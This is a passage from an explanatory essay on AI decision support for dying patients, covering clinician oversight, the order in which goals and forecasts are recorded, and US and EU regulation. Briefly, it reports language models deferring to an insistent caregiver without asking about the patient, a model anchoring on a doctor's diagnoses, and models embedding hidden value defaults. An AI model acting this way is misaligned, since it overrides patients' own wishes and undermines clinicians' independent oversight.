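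Real nurses may have less power to object. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, write that nurses often have to use untested tools and receive no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Their publisher, the AI Now Institute, campaigns against the AI industry's power, and the report is openly advocacy. It opens with a fictional nurse based on several real nurses' experiences, and on responsibility it cites a nurses' union and a magazine article. Wells and Park also held focus groups with nurses. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

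The weakest assumption behind human oversight is that clinicians know what their patients want. Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues (2022), in *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, interviewed staff at a university hospital. The staff said that decisions about resuscitation suffered from too little knowledge of patients' preferences, too little time, and personal bias. Many were open to help from AI. Unaided doctors are therefore less careful and well informed than is often assumed in arguments for human oversight. That is a reason to give them machine advice, but equally a reason not to rely on them to notice when the advice conflicts with a patient's wishes.

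The same difficulty is more acute in emergency departments. In *Balancing Efficiency and Empathy*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) cite research in which fewer than a fifth of older emergency patients had a serious illness conversation there, and note that the standard guide for these conversations takes more than 20 minutes. The 11 doctors and nurses they interviewed wanted AI to gather information, support them during conversations and write the notes, but worried about losing human connection and their own autonomy.

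Patients seem to want much the same division of labour. Rhee, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists*, interviewed 22 people about AI in palliative care. The interviewees valued the relationship between doctor and patient above the AI's performance, thought that people have intuition and nuance that AI lacks, and agreed that the tools need oversight. They also expected AI to make care more efficient and more unified. The patients and care partners all came from one hospital clinic, and the researchers chose the professionals partly for their interest in AI. The interviews are a guide to what people value, but they can't show whether a doctor's intuition catches a program's mistakes. Rhee and colleagues recommend oversight committees, which could check a program before anyone uses it but would not know what Ruth wants.

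### Accurate advice with someone else's values

Suppose a program accurately forecasts that the third course of drugs will give Ruth two extra months, and recommends it. Her oncologist checks for mistakes, finds none, and goes ahead. The oncologist has shown no automation bias as the experiments measure it. But the recommendation, like Watson's rankings, also rests on a value judgment that neither she nor Ruth agreed to.

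Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, calls this an attributability gap. It arises when a program presupposes values that significantly influence a decision but that the decision-maker has not endorsed as her own. Zeiser distinguishes attributability from accountability, which concerns whom to blame, and from answerability, which is the ability to justify a decision to others. If Ruth complained, the hospital might know exactly which doctor to blame but still not know whose judgment had put two months above comfort. The gap remains even if the doctor happens to share the program's values, because she can't have exercised her judgment on a question she didn't know was there.

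Some programs reflect the values of other doctors. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* describes a system based on the choices of 36 intensive care specialists and trainees. For each of 25 invented patients, they chose whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, continue it for a trial week, or withdraw it. The system estimates what they would decide for a new patient. The patient's values were among the most important factors in the model, but the doctors' choices determined how much weight those values received. If Martin's doctor followed the system, she would be adopting those doctors' view of how much his wishes should count. She could at least see the weighting on the screen, which uses colours to show how strongly each factor favours continuing or stopping treatment.

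Zeiser proposes three remedies: let users examine and endorse a program's values, let them substitute their own, or have the program supply only facts. Supplying only facts helps, but developers still make value judgments when they decide what to predict and which data to use. For example, a program that forecasts six-month mortality gives no advice about chemotherapy, but its developers still decided that death was the outcome worth predicting.

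A sceptic could reply that doctors have always relied on other people's value judgements. They follow committee guidelines, and few could say how the committee weighed nausea against survival. Zeiser accepts that some of this reliance is unavoidable and that ownership comes in degrees. That seems right, and it means the gap matters most where reasonable patients disagree, as they do about late chemotherapy, and hardly at all for antibiotics in septic shock.

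The theory also needs an addition for medicine, because Zeiser focuses mainly on the decision-maker's values. An oncologist who sincerely believed that survival always comes first could endorse the program's ranking and close the gap as far as she was concerned, but she would still be imposing that ranking on Ruth.

### What it takes to own a decision

If we include the patient's values, a clinician owns her part in a decision when:

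1. She knows what the program forecasts for each option and which outcomes its ranking counts.
2. She knows what the patient wants, or how good the evidence about it is.
3. She can explain how the chosen option serves those wishes, without giving the recommendation itself as the reason.
4. She had the time and authority to choose differently.

Ruth's oncologist would meet these conditions if she could tell Ruth that the drugs might add two months, that the program does not account for sickness, and that going home fits what Ruth has said. The choice belongs to Ruth. A doctor who clicks "accept" 60 times a shift meets none of the conditions, even if every recommendation is correct. Legal requirements for human oversight may be easier or harder to satisfy.

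The evidence that explanations from the program help is mixed. In the simulated ward, physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations on it or go back to the patient's chart to find out what was wrong. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly notes that people defer more when advice is harder to check. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the citations, a kind of explanation, made both right and wrong answers more persuasive.

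Most explanations also don't address what a patient like Ruth has to decide. A program can show that the spread of cancer to her liver affected its recommendation, but this doesn't help her judge whether two months are worth the sickness. A plain statement that the ranking is based on months of survival and doesn't account for nausea would be more useful. Her doctor could check that against Ruth's wishes in a few seconds, without knowing how the program works.

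### Recording goals before seeing the advice

A hospital could make these conditions easier to meet by having clinicians record the patient's goals before they open the program's advice. For Ruth, the steps might be:

1. Her oncologist asks what matters most to her, what she fears, and what she would put up with and for how long. She writes down the answers in Ruth's words, with the date: comfort first, but the wedding in May.
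2. The oncologist notes her own estimate of how long Ruth has and what she would suggest.
3. She opens the program and looks at its forecasts of survival and side effects for each option before any ranking.
4. She and Ruth compare the options with the recorded goals. Ruth can revise them, and the oncologist keeps both versions with the reason for the change.
5. Ruth chooses, and the oncologist records why, including any disagreement with the program.

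At first, Martin's case is too urgent for his doctors to follow the order. On the night he arrives, they check for a refusal of treatment and then treat him, with a program's help if the program works well. Over the next two days, someone with time to listen asks his sister how he has dealt with illness, pain and dependence on other people. By the fourth day, the doctors have written down what they know about his wishes and marked what they don't know as "unknown". They look at the forecasts with and without dialysis only after doing this. If they start dialysis, they set a date to review it.

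Recording Martin's wishes as "unknown" is better than leaving the page blank, because readers of a blank page can easily mistake a default that favours survival for his own view. The sister's account should be recorded as evidence of what he would want, because language models often yield to an insistent caregiver without asking about the patient.

Some experimental evidence supports this order. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance. A doctor who has already seen an 80% risk of death may also question Martin's sister differently and interpret the answers differently. A dated record also lets people check later whether the advice was based on Ruth's goals or her goals were adjusted to fit it.

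There is also credible evidence against having physicians form their own judgment first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 physicians to see a language model's opinion before or after making their own diagnosis. Overall scores were 85% for those who saw it before and 82% for those who saw it after, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Recording an answer first doesn't guarantee independence either, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all did so and still gave up correct answers.

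Everett and colleagues found that the model could also anchor on the doctor's diagnoses. When it was given the physician's three diagnoses, its supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it was not. Ruth's oncologist should therefore enter her own prognosis only after the program has produced its forecast. She should enter Ruth's goals only when the program ranks the options, because wanting to reach May doesn't make Ruth more likely to reach it.

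These experiments were about diagnosis, which has a right answer whatever the patient wants. Goals are different because people need some facts to form them. Ruth can say that comfort matters most without a forecast, but she can't sensibly say whether she wants the drugs until she knows what they are likely to do. The first record should therefore cover what she cares about and leave the choice of treatment until she has seen the forecasts.

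Following this order also takes time, which is short in an emergency department, and an early record can mislead staff who treat it as final. Sometimes a machine's prompt has to come first anyway, because the conversation might never happen without it. A list of names without risk figures, like Pennsylvania's, is a workable compromise. An oncologist who finds Ruth's name on such a list can ask what she wants before either of them sees a risk figure.

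## Laws and standards for machine-supported decisions

American and European law do not require Ruth's oncologist to record her goals before consulting a program. Regulators have mostly dealt instead with whether software needs approval before sale, who may refuse to pay for care because of its output, what patients and clinicians have a right to know, and who pays when the advice does harm. They wrote most of these rules for diagnosis or insurance, so the rules cover the care of dying patients unevenly.

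### Which programs need approval in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of that definition. A program is now exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
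2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations, without replacing her judgment.
4. It lets her review the basis of each recommendation for herself, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the program.

A program that fails any one of these criteria is a medical device. Its maker then usually needs FDA clearance, often by showing that the program is about as safe and effective as a device already on the market.

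The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is final but not binding. It is more lenient than the 2022 version, which treated any risk score for a specific disease as grounds for calling software a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the agency has deleted that statement. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency applies this policy to several risk scores but could withdraw it later. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the change to the administration's emphasis on deregulation.

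The FDA is lenient, for example, with a program that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, for use in planning and shared decision-making beforehand. But it still counts a program as a device if it predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. The FDA reasons that a doctor with minutes to act cannot check the basis of the advice and is more prone to automation bias. For the same reason, it lists as devices sepsis alarms and software that watches hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of decline. The New Jersey ward alerts, which the software recalculates every 15 minutes, closely resemble that last example.

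Urgency is a sensible guide to whether a doctor can catch a mistake, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much harm the mistake would do. Martin's doctors might take two days to decide whether to stop his ventilator. A program that used his diagnoses and a few test results to forecast his chance of surviving a year might be exempt from the device rules because nobody had to act on the forecast at once, although an error could lead to his death.

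Patients' wishes appear in the guidance. In one example of software it treats leniently, a program drafts a plan for treating cognitive impairment using the patient's preferences, age and other illnesses. In another, a program ranks cancer drugs and gives the doctor the basis of the ranking, which would let Ruth's oncologist see whether the drugs were ranked by survival. But a program can meet all four conditions without taking Ruth's wishes into account.

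Software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers is a medical device, though the FDA does not enforce the device rules against some low-risk products. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on the use its maker intends. A company that sells a general chatbot and does not market it for medical decisions can therefore stay mostly outside the rules, even if a patient's sister asks the chatbot about dialysis.

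### The two European regimes

In the European Union, a program may have to satisfy both the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act of 2024. Under the Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and the class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent assessor must normally examine products in class IIa or higher before sale. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs such an assessment, or a safety component of one. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices are high-risk for this reason. Annex III of the Act separately lists uses that are high-risk in themselves, including emergency patient triage and the pricing of life and health insurance.

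In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gave practical guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that a maker cannot avoid the high-risk category by choosing a lighter form of assessment that device law allows. Many mortality models, however, begin in hospitals that build them for their own patients. Device law allows this without an outside assessor under certain conditions, so a model that a hospital built and never sold may fall outside the high-risk rules altogether.

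The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital could therefore buy a sedation program in July 2028 and run it for years without these duties ever applying, though device law would apply throughout.

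MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade association, argued for applying the AI requirements through device law alone, and was disappointed when legislators kept both regimes. Its complaint about duplication has some merit, because device law already requires risk management and clinical evidence. The July regulation gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties can be dropped where device law protects people equally well. According to Taylor Wessing, a Commission proposal of December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework.

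The AI Act covers human oversight in much more detail than device law does. In the European Commission's published text, Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Another article requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

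*Automation bias* is unusual in a statute, and lawyers question whether it belongs there. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on makers and so deals inadequately with design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A warning on the screen might satisfy that duty, but the experiments on doctors give little reason to expect much from a warning alone. The July regulation also softened the Act's training rule for all AI systems. Hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

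These duties cover three of the conditions for a clinician to own a decision (authority, an understanding of the program, and the ability to choose differently), but not knowledge of the patient. A doctor who knew the sedation program's error rate and overrode it whenever it was wrong would be an exemplary overseer under Article 14, even if she had never asked Ruth how she felt about pain.

### Who may refuse to pay for care

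Insurers face more direct rules. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to judge whether care is medically necessary from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. The following month, CMS told insurers that they could use an algorithm in these decisions, but that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending payment for nursing-home care. Ending payment on that basis is the practice at issue in the nH Predict litigation. The insurer must assess the patient's actual condition, and a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review any denial on medical grounds. CMS later proposed further rules on insurers' use of AI, mainly to prevent discrimination, but did not include them in the final rule it issued in April 2025.

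California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter. An algorithm may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. Any software the insurer uses must consider the individual's circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. The state must be able to inspect the software, and the insurer must review its performance periodically. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed similar laws.

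State laws cannot do much for the patients in the best-known disputes, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Federal law also shields many large employers' own health plans from state regulation. Even where the California law applies, a plan whose physicians have only three minutes for each case can technically comply while its decisions still depend mostly on the algorithm.

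A harder problem is that the rules consider "individual circumstances" only as they bear on medical need. If Ruth wanted extra therapy for a broken hip before the wedding, her doctor could put this in the notes and the reviewer would have to read them, but payment would still depend on whether she needed skilled care. The rules also protect patients only from insurers withholding care. SB 1120 allows a program to approve a third course of chemotherapy automatically, and an insurer has no duty to find out whether Ruth wants it.

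### What patients and clinicians must be told

For clinicians, the main American disclosure rule comes from the federal programme that certifies electronic health records. Since January 2025, companies with certified records systems have had to let users see 31 facts about each predictive model they supply. These include its purpose, its intended users, the data it learned from, how well it performed in outside tests, and how the developer checked it for fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements, often called model cards, to reduce the burden on developers. Without them, a hospital that wanted the facts would have to ask for them in its contract, and the FDA's condition about reviewing the basis of a recommendation would be one of the few federal reasons to disclose anything. Even with a model card, Ruth's oncologist might learn how accurately a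 program predicts six-month mortality but not how a separate ranking weighs survival against sickness.

Whether patients must be told that AI was used in their care depends mostly on the state. In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must label the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. Texas has stricter rules. Since September 2025, practitioners there have had to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations, and a broader law that took effect in January 2026 requires disclosure when AI plays a part in a health service or treatment. In an emergency, the notice may come later. Someone like Martin could not read the notice, so under the Texas law his personal representative could receive it instead.

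The AI Act's rules on informing people do not cover all medical AI. Under Article 26.11, organisations that use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must inform them, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Both apply only to uses listed in Annex III. A sedation program that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device is not listed there, so neither provision covers its patients. The Act also requires makers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. But according to RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, the Commission's guidelines exempt tools that only trained health professionals use, because those professionals already know they are using AI.

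European data protection law restricts decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing, and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, the law might also cover a hospital whose doctors nearly always followed a mortality score, even if a doctor signed the form. That argument is untested in medicine, and these rights may not help where doctors do exercise judgment.

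None of this amounts to a general duty to obtain consent before using AI advice. In 2020, the American legal scholar Glenn Cohen concluded that existing law on informed consent mostly does not require doctors to disclose that a program helped them form a recommendation. That seems right for ordinary use. Ruth does not have to consent to her oncologist reading a textbook, and a long form about software would tell her little.

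Consent law may still protect Ruth more than the disclosure statutes do. In England and in many American states, a doctor must explain the risks and alternatives that a reasonable patient would consider important. In Ruth's case, these clearly include the prospect of two extra months, most of them spent sick, and the option of going home. An oncologist who told her only that the computer recommended the drugs would fail that duty, whether or not the oncologist mentioned AI. The case for telling patients about the program itself is stronger when it is experimental, when it acts without a doctor's review, or when its ranking leaves out something they have said they care about.

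### Who is liable when a clinician follows or rejects the advice

Using a program does not change a doctor's basic legal duty. In an American malpractice case, the patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of reasonably competent practice and that this caused an injury. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this rule to machine advice in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019. A doctor who gives standard treatment is generally safe from liability, whether the program recommended that treatment or the doctor rejected its advice to do something unusual, even if the choice turns out to be wrong and the patient suffers. A doctor who follows unusual advice risks liability if it goes badly.

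The law rewards doctors for using a program to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of the program's value. In septic shock, for instance, a doctor who gave vasopressin earlier than her colleagues would because a program recommended it would be taking a legal risk. This could reverse if programs become part of standard practice, because ignoring one might then look negligent.

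Jurors may already care less about customary medical practice than the theory assumes. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received a program's advice about a drug dose. The doctor seemed more reasonable for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it, but got no similar benefit from rejecting advice to depart from that dose. The participants read short written cases, without lawyers or expert witnesses, and there are still too few real verdicts about medical AI to check the result against.

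Professional bodies put most of the responsibility on the clinician. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain accountable for their decisions and should be ready to explain why they followed or departed from its advice. The American Medical Association wants more of the liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm, often the developer. That is fairer to an oncologist who could not have discovered a flaw in the training data. Hospitals can also be liable, such as when they install a program carelessly or ignore reports that it is failing. A federal anti-discrimination rule that took effect in May 2025 also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

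Developers face growing liability for harm involving AI. Since January 2026, California has barred companies and users from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to obtain evidence about complex systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A companion directive on AI liability would have made fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

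These rules are built around injuries, and it is much less clear what a patient can recover if the program was accurate and the treatment was standard, but she did not want it. Treating a competent patient who has refused is unlawful in itself, but courts have struggled to set damages for unwanted survival. In 1996 the Ohio Supreme Court denied damages for "wrongful living" to the estate of a man whom a nurse had revived against his instructions. Twenty years later, Georgia's highest court allowed a lawsuit to go ahead against a hospital and doctor accused of putting an elderly woman on a ventilator without consulting the granddaughter she had chosen to make decisions for her. If nobody has refused treatment and a doctor merely passes on a program's recommendation that favors survival, the patient has little to sue for.

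### Voluntary standards

The documents that do ask about patients' goals are mostly voluntary. The most detailed is *The PALLI-AI Framework*, which three members of Spain's palliative care society published in September 2026. Its 22 items are each worded twice, once for researchers reporting a study and once for developers building a tool. Several deal directly with problems in the cases of Ruth and Martin:

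| Item | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|
| Justified target | Make care that matches the patient's goals the target, and refuse to substitute cost or survival |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy safeguard | Stop a prediction from silently triggering the withdrawal of treatment that would confirm it |
| No algorithmic surrogate | Keep documented wishes authoritative, and support the human surrogate without replacing her |
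| Pathway-initiation safeguards | Require a clinician's authorisation before any output starts or stops end-of-life care, and keep the step reversible |
| Validation on palliative outcomes | Judge the tool on goal-concordant care and quality of life instead of AUC |

The fourth item draws on the failure of the Liverpool Care Pathway, a well-meant British set of steps for looking after dying patients that involved no AI. Staff sometimes applied it as a compulsory routine, which contributed to harm, and the health service withdrew it after an independent review. Software that enrolled patients automatically could repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

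The framework's developers applied it to four published studies, including the Mayo trial. Of the 88 combinations of study and item, 15 did not apply. In the other 73, the studies reported the item fully in 10, partly in 32 and not at all in 31. None of the studies adequately reported a safeguard against self-fulfilling prophecies where one was relevant, or reported who was responsible for the tool and how anyone would notice if it began to hasten deaths. Published papers can omit things that hospitals do, so these results are stronger evidence about reporting than about practice.

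PALLI-AI is also a first draft by a small group, and a panel of 30 to 45 people has yet to revise it. No patients, families, developers or regulators took part, and only three of its items are based on controlled comparisons. The framework has no pass mark, so a developer could fill in all 22 boxes and still build a bad tool, as PALLI-AI acknowledges. Still, a hospital choosing a product could already put most of the framework's questions to the supplier.

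A symposium on responsible AI in health care proposed "Values In the Model" labels, modelled on food nutrition labels, to reveal the hidden priorities in AI systems. According to Basu, the labels would disclose a system's defaults for allocating resources, including any influence of the seller's business model, and for weighing matters such as risk and quality of life for an individual. The symposium concluded that no existing organisation has the mix of technical, clinical and ethical expertise to run the scheme.

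Basu's small experiment suggests that one label per model would be too crude. When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its own advice at 4 out of 5 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its own at 2 in both. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and a company's next model might behave differently, so somebody would have to measure the values again for each specialty and each version.

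Labels would be easier to write for programs with an explicit reward function. The label on the joint sedation policy could give its ten-to-one weighting of death against pain and state that patients did not choose it. The doctor would then know that the advice might not suit Ruth. But the label would only disclose the default weighting, and the doctor would still have to act on that information.

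General guidance on AI in health care is less specific. The first of six principles in the WHO's 2021 guidance is to protect autonomy, meaning that people should stay in control of medical decisions. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, tell patients about its use where appropriate, monitor quality, check for bias, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. These are sound practices. A hospital that adopted them would probably discover a failing mortality model sooner, but they would not show whether a well-functioning model was steering patients towards treatment they did not want.

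### Three programs under the rules

The binding rules on software deal mainly with safety, accuracy, discrimination and the clinician's power to overrule it. None of them requires a program's advice to fit the patient's goals. The duty to respect those goals falls on people, through the law on consent, advance refusals and decisions for patients without capacity. A hospital quality measure that American Medicare adopted in 2024 comes slightly closer to such a requirement. Hospitals themselves report whether they have procedures for recording older patients' goals, but they do not have to report whether any software uses those records.

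The table applies the rules to three commercial programs. The classifications are best guesses, because regulators classify each product by its exact purpose and design.

| Program | United States | European Union | Most relevant PALLI-AI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality alert that prompts a conversation | Possibly exempt, or a device under the FDA's lenient policy | Probably a medical device, and high-risk from August 2028 | Justified target; self-fulfilling prophecy safeguard |
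| Sedation recommender in intensive care | Device | Medical device in a higher class, and high-risk from August 2028 | Validation on palliative outcomes |
| Preference predictor for patients without capacity | Unclear | Unclear | No algorithmic surrogate |

A mortality alert like Pennsylvania's is similar to the FDA's lung transplant example in that it predicts months ahead and leaves time to think. It would still have to let clinicians review the basis for its predictions, which a bare list of names does not do. This requirement seems to conflict with the advice to ask about a patient's goals before looking at her risk, but a company could satisfy both by keeping the figures and the explanation one click away, for the oncologist to open after the conversation. The larger risk is that doctors would begin to cite the same score as a reason to stop treatment, a use its maker had never tested.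 American doctors are generally allowed to use devices in ways the FDA has not reviewed, so the hospital would be responsible for preventing this.

The sedation recommender gets the closest scrutiny because it would set doses hour by hour from continuous readings, and so fails several of the FDA's conditions. American and European regulators would want evidence that its doses are safe and that its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients. Weighing benefits against risks involves values, and since 2016 the FDA has invited device makers to submit studies of how patients make that trade-off. A developer could use such a study to replace the arbitrary weight of ten with one that former intensive care patients had helped to choose. But these studies are optional, and the resulting weight would suit the typical patient, so an approved program could still recommend cautious pain relief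 for Ruth when she would prefer the stronger kind.

The preference predictor is the only one of the three designed solely to find out what the patient wants, and it may be the one that product rules cover least. Device law covers software for diagnosing, predicting or treating disease, and software that predicts a patient's choice arguably does none of these. A regulator could decide that an output such as "would refuse dialysis" is effectively treatment advice. Until one does, a company might be able to sell a predictor that is right 70% of the time without showing anyone how often it misses a refusal. Data protection law would limit the predictor's use of Martin's messages and health records, at least in Europe.

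The law on patients without capacity would limit how Martin's doctors could use the prediction. In England it could not count as an advance refusal, and would at most be evidence of his wishes. In an American state that requires clear and convincing evidence before anyone stops life-sustaining treatment, a probability drawn from his emails would likely not be enough, though one of the emails themselves might be.
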